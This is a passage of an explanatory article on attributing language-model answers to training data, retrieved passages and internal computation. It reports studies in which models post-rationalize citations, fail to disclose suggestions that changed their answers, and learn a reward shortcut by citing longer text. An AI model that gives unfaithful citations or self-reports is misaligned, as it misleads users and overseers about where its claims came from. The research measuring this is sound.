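gradient of standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds loss

where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. If the model already gives "1881" a probability of 0.99 when it reads an article on the Lichterfelde line, the standard gradient for that token is a hundredth of the log-odds one. The better the model has learned the date, the less credit the estimate gives to the word that taught it. The rest of the article then dilutes this small signal further, because the usual methods average over every token.

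The researchers therefore switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 points. They also tested the new loss by retraining on a separate set of real facts. When they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest, the retrained model's accuracy fell by 8% with the old loss and by 40% with the new one. This is stronger evidence than a ranking score because the researchers removed the documents and measured the effect. The result applies to a group of documents rather than to any single one, but a group is probably the right unit for a fact like this one.

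A rare fact is easier to trace. If only one page in the training data gave the Tram Museum's opening hours, and the model could state them without being given any passages, it very probably learned them from that page. The main alternative is that it guessed correctly, since many museums open on the same days.

### Training a model to name its sources

The methods so far work out where a fact came from after the model has been trained. Developers can instead train the model to cite its training documents. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) inserted an identifier into the text of each training document, then trained the model to answer questions and add the identifier of a supporting document.

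The test used a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 100,000 documents made of facts about invented people. Placing the identifier once at the end of a document taught the model to link it to the document as a whole, but not to single facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked better, but increased the training text by about 80%. With repetition, the model named the right document first for 47.3% of its correct answers from documents it had read but never practised citing. Each fact appeared in only one document, so a correct citation identified the fact's origin. In ordinary training data, a correct citation might name just one of thousands of documents containing the same fact.

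In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved to real text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and the wider web, and used document titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each document helped the model cite passages it could quote, but not facts it had to paraphrase or combine. They therefore generated extra training text that linked titles to their facts and facts to their titles. This raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points over the simpler approach. The model could choose only from titles in the collection, so it couldn't invent a source.

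The model could still cite the wrong page. The base model had probably been trained on much of Wikipedia before this training began, so it may have learned a fact from one page and later learned to attach another page's title to it. Such a citation would be post-rationalized even though both pages were in the training data. Huang and colleagues also included newly written fictional documents, which can't have been in the base model's training data. These test more cleanly whether the cited document taught the fact.

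### Which chatbots each method can be used on

The methods differ greatly in the access they require.

| Method | What it needs | Where it can be used |
|---|---|---|
| Asking without the passages | A way to turn off search and memory | Many commercial chatbots |
| Contradicting the model | A way to add text to the context | Almost any chatbot |
| Text matching | The full training data, with an index | OLMo, or any model whose developer runs the search |
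| Influence estimates | Training data, weights and a great deal of computing | Open models with public data, or the developer's own |
| Training to cite | Control over the training | Only models that a developer trains this way |

The methods that search the training data need more than the model's weights, and many developers release the weights but keep the training data private. An outsider can then measure how likely the model is to write "1881" when given no passages, but can't search the documents it learned from. Searching a public collection of web pages instead would find text that agrees with the sentence, but the model may never have read that text.

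Companies that run closed chatbots have their models' training data and weights, so they could offer something like OLMoTrace. Influence estimates would be harder to provide at that scale. Applying attribution methods to only part of a model's weights saves computing, but Augenstein notes that it can give unintuitive or contradictory results.

A parent using a closed chatbot can repeat the question with search and memory turned off and check the date in an encyclopedia, but cannot find out which training documents the model learned the date from.

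## Testing whether the model used the source it cited

Removal tests measure which passages an answer depended on, but they don't test the citation marker that the reader sees. A planting test examines the marker. The evaluator copies a few words from the model's answer into a passage the answer didn't cite, asks the question again, and checks whether the citation moves to that passage.

### Moving a citation with four words

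Khan and Bhuyan ran this test in September 2026 for *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. One of their examples starts with the question "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?"

1. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read five retrieved passages and answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker. It cited passage 1, from the article on Ledger. The prompt required exactly one citation per sentence.
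2. The researchers copied four words of that sentence, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. This passage summarizes the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
3. They gave the altered passages to the same model with the same prompt.
4. In the new answer, they looked for the sentence that shared the most words with the original one and checked its citation. The model still named Ledger, but it now cited passage 4.

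Passage 1 was still in the context and still supported the answer. The planted fragment breaks off before it names a role, so even the altered passage 4 doesn't say that Ledger played the Joker.

### The original experiment

Wallat and colleagues devised the test for Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to cite sources. They used Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, and gave the model five passages for each question. They then inserted cited phrases, usually two to four tokens long, into three kinds of passage and ran the model again.

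The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those cases, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was chosen at random, 55% when the answer already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it. The paper's widely quoted "up to 57%" of citations comes from the last of these rates.

The 57% covers only the tests where the statement came back. As a share of all the tests, it would be about 36% to 40%. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, so in some of the 57% it may have kept the original citation and added one to the altered passage. The researchers did not report how often the model would have cited the same passages with nothing planted in them.

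### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Khan and Bhuyan added that missing control. They ran the model on the same context without the planted words and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

They also counted every test, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the new answer. Those words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, because the model had written them originally.

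The table works through the subtraction for Natural Questions.

| Where the words went | Cited, with planting | Cited, without planting | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage the answer had not cited | 52/371 = 14.0% | 0/371 = 0% | 14.0 points |
| A passage from a different question | 40/371 = 10.8% | 0/371 = 0% | 10.8 points |
| A passage already cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 58/69 = 84.1% | 69/69 = 100% | −15.9 points |

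The zero in the first row is a result of the experiment's design. Removing the planted words restores the original context exactly, and the model always picked the most probable next token, so it repeated its original answer. The researchers had chosen the passage because that answer didn't cite it for the sentence in question. The same reasoning would apply to Wallat and colleagues' 57% if Command R+ also gave identical answers to identical inputs.

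The raw rates in the last row overstate post-rationalization. The researchers had picked passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, so the citation rate without planting was 100%. After they planted the words, the model cited these passages less often, in 79% to 90% of the new answers across the four sets of questions. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the attributable rate for Natural Questions was 13.0 points (9 of 69 against none).

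The main measure, planting in a retrieved but uncited passage, gave rates of 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI (questions with many answers), 14.8% on HAGRID (information-seeking questions) and 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web pages instead of Wikipedia. The paper's summary figure of one citation in seven fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. A rate from one collection is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave on another.

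Some of these moves may also be harmless, since the uncited passages may already have supported the answer, which nobody checked. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single document, so a citation could move to a neighbouring passage on the same subject. Using passages from a different question largely avoids this problem. With those passages, the attributable rates were lower, at 10.8, 4.4, 7.6 and 2.1 points, but still clearly above what happened without planting.

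### Search agents rewarded for correct answers

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to train search agents, which are models that decide when to search. The agent attempts a question many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Usually the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents that other groups had trained from it in this way.

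| | Starting model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training for correct answers did not noticeably improve the citations, which is unsurprising because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still earns its full reward. Only one of the twelve differences was statistically significant, with R-Search 3.0 points worse than the starting model on RAGTruth. That result weakened when the researchers planted words in passages from other questions or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

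The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller one. On HAGRID, for example, the 95% confidence interval for ReSearch runs from 4.9 points better than the starting model to 2.5 points worse. That interval includes a fall from 14.8% to about 10%, which would remove a third of the moved citations. On RAGTruth, the intervals rule out an improvement of one point or more.

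The agents were also working in an unfamiliar format, because they had learned to search over several rounds but here had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the starting model. The agents' citations might be better or worse when they do their own searching.

### What a moved citation can prove

A citation that moves shows that the marker can follow matching words even when a better source is available, so the marker isn't a reliable record of where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan go further and say the model in the Ledger example already knew the answer, but the planting test didn't measure that. The model may have read Ledger's name in passage 1 both times and then cited the passage whose wording matched most closely.

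The move also doesn't show that the original citation was wrong. In the first run, the model may have taken the name from passage 1 and cited it correctly. The second run had a different context, and the planted words may have made the model more likely to write "Heath Ledger plays the". If so, passage 4 influenced the new answer without supporting it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the inserted text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states. *How Do LLMs Cite?* takes up that work by studying how a model produces its citations.

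A citation that doesn't change during the test isn't proof of faithfulness either. A model could answer from memory and then choose the passage that best matches the meaning of its answer. It would cite the Ledger article every time and pass the test. The attributable rate could therefore be higher or lower than the share of unfaithful citations.

A citation is faithful if the document is in the context, supports the claim, and causally influenced the response. The planting experiment guarantees only the first condition. It tests causal influence indirectly and doesn't test support, though a separate check of the altered passage against the claim would.

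Wallat and colleagues proposed altering the fact in the cited source to test whether the source influenced the answer. They also proposed adding irrelevant documents, which should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Planting words from the answer in another passage is a version of the second test only, and an imperfect one, because the passage is then no longer quite irrelevant. Khan and Bhuyan raise a similar doubt. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, so citing one that contains the answer's words could count as following instructions. They did not check any of the moved citations by hand to see how often that explanation fits.

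An evaluator can narrow the possibilities by also asking the question without passages and by changing the actor's name in passage 1. It will still be hard to tell which source the model used when the passage and the model's memory agree. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared nine models' internal states with and without a passage. The comparison helped them tell whether the passage came from the training data, but they say it can't certify which source a model used for a particular answer.

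### Asking the model what it relied on

An evaluator could also ask the model what information it used. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) required models to end each answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON", naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". In the main test, the supplied information was a user's hesitant suggestion of an answer. The researchers then asked the question four more times without the suggestion.

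A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present but at most once in the four runs without it. It counted as non-influential if the model gave that answer in at least three of those four runs, or didn't give it with the suggestion present. The test excluded the remaining cases, where the model gave the answer in two of the four runs. The score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model named and the share of non-influential ones that it left out. Guessing and always writing "none" both score 0.50.

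Eleven commercial models answered 1,708 questions in October 2026 and scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them mentioned the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% of such cases. GPT-5 mini mentioned 71% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, but also 65% of those that had not, so its score was (0.71 + (1 − 0.65))/2 = 0.53.

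Whether a model names a source also depends on the kind of information. On a smaller set of questions, Qwen3-8B, an open model, never named a user's suggestion that had changed its answer. It named a search result in 94% of the cases where the result had affected its answer, and in 49% of those where it hadn't. With longer passages that argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 98% and 65%. If chatbots behave similarly, a parent who asks where an answer came from will hear too much about web pages and too little about their own remarks.

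Some of these apparently false citations may be accurate, because removal tests, including this comparison, can miss a source that the model used but didn't need.

Other evidence suggests that models' self-reports are more than guesses made after answering. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or the model's own knowledge. A model that read "The capital of France is Tokyo" would answer "Tokyo" and report the document as its source.

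The researchers then let the model answer, changed or removed the document, and asked about the source. They kept the intermediate results the model had stored for the question and answer. The model's report of its source never changed. When they replaced those stored results with ones from a run with a different document, the report switched in every case, although the question and answer were worded the same. The report therefore depended on something the model had computed while answering.

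This doesn't make the reports accurate. The researchers kept only runs that began with the report they expected. When the document said "Paris", they expected the model to cite the document, even though the model could have named the capital of France without it. They say the stored information may record that the document contained the answer, that the model used the document, or both.

### Training for faithful citation

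Zhou and colleagues also trained models to report their sources more accurately, with a method called CREDIT. It measures whether a piece of information changed the model's answer, rewrites only the "RELIED ON" line to match, and trains the model on the corrected responses. The training examples covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI.

For users' suggestions, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it also does well, because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer unless someone has suggested it. In the harder cases, where the answer matches the suggestion but the model might have given it anyway, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

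Training also helped with the longer passages. Depending on the training run, the model still named 86% to 92% of the passages that had mattered, and it wrongly named 21% to 38% of the others, down from 65%. But training on suggestions alone made reports about search results worse, and no version of training reliably taught models to disclose notes in the operator's instructions.

Simpler approaches helped little. A stricter instruction to name only information that had changed the answer raised Qwen3-8B's score to just 0.56. Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning worked there (0.74), but the line shown to the user stayed at chance (0.50). Users of a product that hides the reasoning would therefore not see the acknowledgement.

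Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, worked on the citations themselves. They rewarded a citation when the cited sentences were enough to produce the statement and the rest of the context was not:

reward = log p(statement | only the cited sentences) − log p(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

Suppose the tram model gives "The Tram Museum is open on Monday" a probability of 0.85 with only passage 1 and 0.30 with only passage 2. The reward for citing passage 1 is log(0.85/0.30) = 1.04, and the reward for citing passage 2 is −1.04. If the model could already give the museum's hours without either passage, the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.93, and the rewards would be 0.02 and −0.02. Training then gets almost no signal in the cases where post-rationalization is most likely.

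The method generated up to ten possible citations for each statement, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer it. Combined with the same selection step during answering, this raised the citation F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model from 73.8 to 79.1 on a benchmark of long documents. However, that score was based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences supported the statements. It didn't measure dependence, as the reward did, so the gain doesn't show how much more often the model used what it cited.

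The highest-reward citations tended to be slightly longer, and a model trained directly on them learned the shortcut of citing more text. Its F1 on one of the question sets fell from 64.1 before training to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs, so the model could no longer use length to tell which citation was better. F1 then rose to 71.5.

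Rewards for search agents show the same division between support and use:

- *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards an agent for backing each step towards its answer with a cited page.
- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) has a language model judge whether the cited documents cover the whole argument, and deducts points for irrelevant ones so that the agent can't win by citing everything.
- *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) compares how likely the agent's next reasoning and search step is with the retrieved evidence visible and with it hidden. This rewards use of the evidence, but it doesn't check which passage the agent cites.

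An agent could satisfy either of the first two rewards by answering from memory and then finding good sources. Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test in training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows planted words. That would discourage crude word matching, but a model might learn only to ignore stray fragments at the ends of passages. Anyone who trains on the planting test should therefore evaluate the result with a different test.

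### A protocol for an evaluator

1. Ask each question several times without passages, to find out which answers the model could have given from memory.
2. Run the full context several times without changing anything, and record how often the citation moves by itself. A commercial chatbot may vary even when its input doesn't.
3. Plant words from the answer in an uncited passage, and separately in a passage from another question. Vary the position, because Khan and Bhuyan always used the end of the passage and so couldn't separate the effect of the words from that of their place.
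4. Repeat the runs with unrelated words of the same length in the same places. Count only citations attached to the original statement, and subtract the rate in these control runs.
5. Change the relevant fact in the passage the model originally cited, and record whether the statement changes with it.
6. If the model also reports its sources, compare the reports with removal tests, and give the rates of omission and false credit separately.
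7. Read a sample of the moved citations to see whether the new passage supported the statement before the planting.
8. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. Draw as many questions as the test contains, allowing repeats, recompute the attributable rate, and do this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Resampling single statements would make the interval too narrow, because statements from one answer share the same passages. On RAGTruth, for example, the starting model's 874 cited sentences came from only 291 answers.
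9. Report the smallest change that the test could reliably have detected, along with the model, prompt and collection.

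## Examining the model's internal computation

A planting test can show that a citation follows matching words, but not how the model chose it. To find out, researchers change values inside the model while it runs and measure the effect on the output. They need the model's weights for this, so nearly all of this work uses open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The main exception is Anthropic's research on its own Claude 3.5 Haiku.

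A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token in its context. The list represents what the model has computed about that token so far, and each of the model's layers updates it in turn. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers, and researchers write L15H8 for head 8 in layer 15. The model uses the last token's list to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

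### Swapping values between two runs

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of the model with its value from another run, to see how that value affects the output. The experimenter needs two prompts that differ as little as possible but lead to different outputs. Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss built such pairs for *How Do LLMs Cite?*, which examines how the computation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct determines whether it adds a citation.

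Both prompts in a pair ask the same question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" The clean prompt includes a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"). The corrupted prompt includes an irrelevant sentence of the same form and length. The instructions tell the model to cite the document if it is relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

After writing "Kampala", the model can open a citation with "[" or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers subtracted the full stop's logit from the bracket's, and used this difference to score each patch:

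score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, which makes the bracket about 55 times as likely as the full stop. In the corrupted run it is −2, which makes the full stop about 7 times as likely as the bracket. The experimenter copies one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the difference rises to 1. The score is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, which means this head's output restored half of the preference for citing.

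Copying values the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, shows which components the model needs in order to cite. The two directions can give very different results. If citing depends on several components together, corrupting any one of them prevents it, but restoring only one has little effect.

### How Llama decides to cite

The results fit that pattern. Corrupting the single head L15H8 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing. In the worked example, that would lower the difference from 4 to below 0.4. But no head restored much alone, and the helpful ones typically contributed 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss describe a large group of heads and MLPs that work in three stages:

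1. **Matching names.** The first MLP adds information to "Uganda" in the document, and this passes to "Uganda" in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, yet swapping the activation at that word is enough to restore or break the citation. The activation seems to mark Uganda as something the document mentions.
2. **Combining signals.** In layers 10 to 20, many heads and MLPs, including L15H8, each have a moderate effect. The researchers suspect that these components check several conditions that must all hold.
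3. **Choosing the bracket.** Later components, including the MLP in layer 16 and head L24H13, raise the bracket's logit relative to the full stop's. They act at the last token of the answer.

The activation at the answer token was not among the most important, though it should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss infer that one process may decide on the citation by matching names while a separate process produces the answer, which would make post-rationalization easy.

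They also tried to correct citations by multiplying the outputs of the important components by a constant. The last two rows of the table use HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several documents.

| Aim | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add missing citations | 1.2 | More than 90% added |
| Remove citations to irrelevant documents | 0.6 | 9 of 13 removed |
| HotpotQA: cite exactly the documents needed | 1.2 | From 0.1% to 2.4% of questions |
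| HotpotQA: also give the right answer | 1.3 | From 4 to 124 of 6,808 questions |

The first repair barely affected the accuracy of the answers, and the second lowered it slightly. The result in the last row is a 31-fold improvement, but the model still failed on more than 98% of the questions. Some of these failures were formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using a bracket.

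Raising a single multiplier across all the single-document questions produced more correct citations, but also slightly more citations to irrelevant documents. A multiplier of 1.1 gave the best balance. The components therefore partly control how much the model cites in general. Amplifying them can add a correct citation, but it doesn't make the model take its answer from the document.

### How strong the evidence for name matching is

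Patching can detect only what differs between the two runs, and here the documents differ in the names they mention. The document that mentions Uganda also always gives its capital, so a model that checked whether the document answered the question would behave the same as one that only looked for the word "Uganda". A document saying "Uganda is a country in East Africa" would distinguish the two models, because only the name-matching one should cite it as the source for Kampala.

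The finding about the answer token is also hard to interpret. The late components act at that token, and according to the paper's summary of the mechanism, a correct answer token is necessary for citing. If the model writes "Kampala" in both runs, the early activations at that token will be similar wherever the answer came from, so swapping them would have little effect.

Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one model and did the patching on examples that share one sentence template. Larger models, or models trained specifically to cite, may work differently. Like the planting tests, their results give a reason to doubt that citations record what the model used.

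### Memory heads and context heads

Other researchers have studied how the model chooses its answer by looking for attention heads that promote either the remembered answer or the one in the supplied text. If heads had such fixed roles, an auditor might be able to tell where a statement came from by seeing which heads contributed to it.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used the same kind of false statement about capitals as Fouilhé and colleagues. For each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b, they calculated how far its output favoured the false capital over the remembered one. One head strongly promoted the remembered answers. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%.

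This head promotes geographical words in particular. On a dataset of mixed facts, such as which company developed a computer chip, the same change reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. Strengthening the head to push the model the other way raised the share of remembered capitals only from 43% to 50%.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) extended the idea to larger groups, labelling the top 5% of heads for each role "memory heads" and "context heads". Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that heads can switch roles. They turned off heads in Gemma-2b one at a time, using prompts that contained either a single false sentence about a capital or a paragraph of coherent, persuasive evidence for the false answer.

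Turning off one head raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 with the single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. Of the four heads whose removal most favoured the false answer with the single sentence, two had the opposite effect with the paragraph.

Intervening on several heads at once also had unpredictable effects. With the persuasive paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most helpful component raised this to 0.12, and on the top three to 0.24, but on the top ten to only 0.14. Li and colleagues explain that a head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers, which other interventions may have changed. A label that an auditor derives from one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

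### Labelling where an answer came from

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt at such a label in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, a study of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They traced each answer's logit backwards through the layers and divided it among the attention heads according to their contributions. They then compared answers that followed a counterfactual passage with answers the model gave from memory without a passage. They labelled the 100 heads that contributed relatively most to the first kind of answer as in-context heads, and the 100 at the other extreme as parametric heads.

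Removing the in-context heads also hurt answers from memory, probably because some of them process the question. Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore separated the heads that process the question from retrieval heads, which copy words from the context. Retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026), a method for helping models read long texts. To test the retrieval heads, Kahardipraja's team inserted the title of a famous poem into an unrelated biography and strengthened these heads' attention to it. Llama's score for reproducing the title was 93%, compared with 16% when they strengthened randomly chosen heads.

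One method labels an answer as coming from the passage or from memory by measuring how strongly each retrieval head favours the answer's first token, then combining these values in a weighted sum. Given one answer of each kind, the sum would be higher for the passage answer 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The heads' attention also identified the exact source token in 84% to 97% of cases.

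These tests used passages that contradicted the model's memory, so the passage and the memory led to different words. If both lead to "Monday", a high score would suggest that retrieval heads had copied the word from passage 1, but the model might have written it even without the passage. The method also detects only copying, so it would miss the inference in the free-entry statement.

Kahardipraja and colleagues also examined only attention heads, although MLPs help to recall facts too. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) found that when a prompt names something in text, early attention to the context can suppress the MLPs that would otherwise recall facts about it. A weak memory signal may therefore mean that the passage suppressed recall of a fact the model could otherwise have retrieved. The study also suggests that later attention to the passage sometimes supports the *remembered*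 answer, so an auditor who sees a head attending to passage 1 can't assume that the answer came from there.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Labelling an answer as "memory" or "passage" also hides any intermediate steps. An attribution graph is an attempt to map those steps, from the words of the prompt to a single output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

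Single neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. It has 30 million units called features, and only a few hundred are active at any token. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so one that responds to mentions of Texas is labeled "Texas". The graph's lines show the estimated effect of each active feature on later features and on the output.

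In an introductory example, Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A graph of the model's computation shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, although the prompt never mentions Texas. The "Texas" features then combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the answer depended on the intermediate step. The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude seems to have combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

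A graph of the free-entry statement might contain a similar chain, from "six" in the parent's message to "under seven" and then "free". An experimenter could test for this chain by replacing the features for six with features for nine and checking whether the chatbot still said entry was free.

### Tracing a reply to a paragraph of instructions

A graph with separate features for every token becomes unmanageable in a long conversation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) makes the graph smaller by averaging the model's activations over a whole turn or paragraph before breaking them into features. The paper uses four layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with up to 128 active features in each. A conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens then has 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120 possible nodes, compared with 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 if each token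 is treated separately.

Averaging features over a turn preserves what persists through it, such as topic or tone, but loses the detail of single words. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of a text's active features and asked it to pick that text out of ten. It was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and up to 95% with token-level ones. But when the model judged which features described a turn more fully, it chose the turn-averaged ones in 88% of their comparisons. Turn-averaged features are therefore better suited to finding which message or instruction shaped a reply than to finding a detail like the child's age.

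To test this use, Der and colleagues wrote a system prompt (the operator's instructions) with 12 paragraphs, and eight user messages that each targeted one paragraph. They measured each paragraph's share of the influence that the graph attributed to the system prompt, and compared it with the share for a neutral request. The targeted paragraph's share rose every time, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" raised the share of the paragraph about showing mathematical working from 6.2% to 7.0%.

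The paragraph that gave the assistant's name had a share of 20.2% even for the neutral request, so anyone looking only for the largest share would probably have concluded that it explained the arithmetic answer. Comparing with a neutral request corrects for that, but the reported figures cover only the target paragraphs, so they don't show whether the target rose more than the other eleven paragraphs. Token-level features gave almost the same increases, so averaging made the graph smaller without making this trace more accurate.

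Averaging helped more with a 14-turn conversation in which the model moved from refusing requests to complying and finally to repetitive nonsense. The researchers traced a path from the nonsense back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and then to earlier turns about nuclear weapons and AI safety. The path led instead to "chemical compound names" and "JSON" when they used token-level features. However, this is a single conversation, and the researchers selected the path by hand.

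They also altered features in 300 other conversations to test the graph's predictions. The effects almost always went in the predicted direction. Their sizes matched the predictions less well for turn-averaged features than for token-level ones, and the match worsened as conversations grew longer.

### How much remains unexplained

Features reproduce the model's computation imperfectly, so attribution graphs include error nodes to represent what the features miss. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a representative graph of a small 18-layer model. Error nodes supplied 20% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's importance. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features.

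When features completely replaced this model's MLPs, with nothing to correct the errors, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features' average reconstruction error was 21.7%. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

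The graphs also leave out how the model computes where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally", and the graph shows a line from the earlier "Sally" to the new one, but not that the model attended to the earlier word because it followed "Aunt". Such a line would still help trace a source. It might show that "Monday" came from passage 1 and not from the parent's question.

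By default, a graph also omits features that the model has suppressed. Claude has features for being unable to answer, which are active unless features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why a model gave a date instead of saying it didn't know might require these missing features.

Activation patching uses the model's own activations, so it avoids the errors of a substitute model. It shows where an activation matters, but the experimenter still has to work out what that activation represents and which path its influence takes through the model.

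All these methods require access to the model's weights and activations. Anthropic could study Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model, but the software it released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) makes graphs for models with public weights. As with Tokengeist, running a closed chatbot's transcript through an open model would show only how the open model processes it. Only the company that runs the closed chatbot can examine the computation that produced the chatbot's reply to the parent.

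## Presenting the trace to the person asking

The parent in the tram example sees a short reply and whatever the builder attaches to it, never a removal test or an attribution graph. The builder could attach citation markers, quotations from the sources, a sentence that ties a new fact to the parent's own words, a mark on unsourced statements, a statement of confidence or limits, or further detail the parent can open.

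### Three versions of the tram reply

The plainest version has only citation markers:

> The Tram Museum is open on Monday (1), and entry is free for your child (2). The first electric tram line opened near Berlin in 1881.

A second version connects the new facts to what the parent said, and marks the sentence about 1881:

> The Tram Museum is open on Monday (1) and might suit your child, since you said they love trams. Entry is free for your child, because they are six and the museum doesn't charge for children under seven (2). The first electric tram line opened near Berlin in 1881 (no source found for this sentence).

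A third version quotes the evidence under each statement, including the parent's own message, and leaves the rest behind a button:

> The Tram Museum is open on Monday.
> *Passage 1: "Tram Museum: open Mondays"*
>
> Entry is free for your child.
> *Passage 2: "Under-sevens: free." Your message: "my six-year-old"*
>
> The first electric tram line opened near Berlin in 1881.
> *No source found in the pages retrieved.*
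>
> *Show the search terms and full pages*

The first version is the quickest to read, but the parent has to notice a missing marker to realize that the last sentence has no source. The second explains why this child gets in free. Its phrase "might suit your child" gives a reason to visit the museum without claiming that the remark about trams led the system to suggest it. That claim would need a recorded path. In the third version, the parent can check both facts, and the age the chatbot assumed, without leaving the conversation, but it is by far the longest and would be tiresome in a reply with twenty statements.

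Most products resemble the first version. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compared nine chatbots as they were in July 2025. All nine put references in the text, six also used a sidebar, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference.

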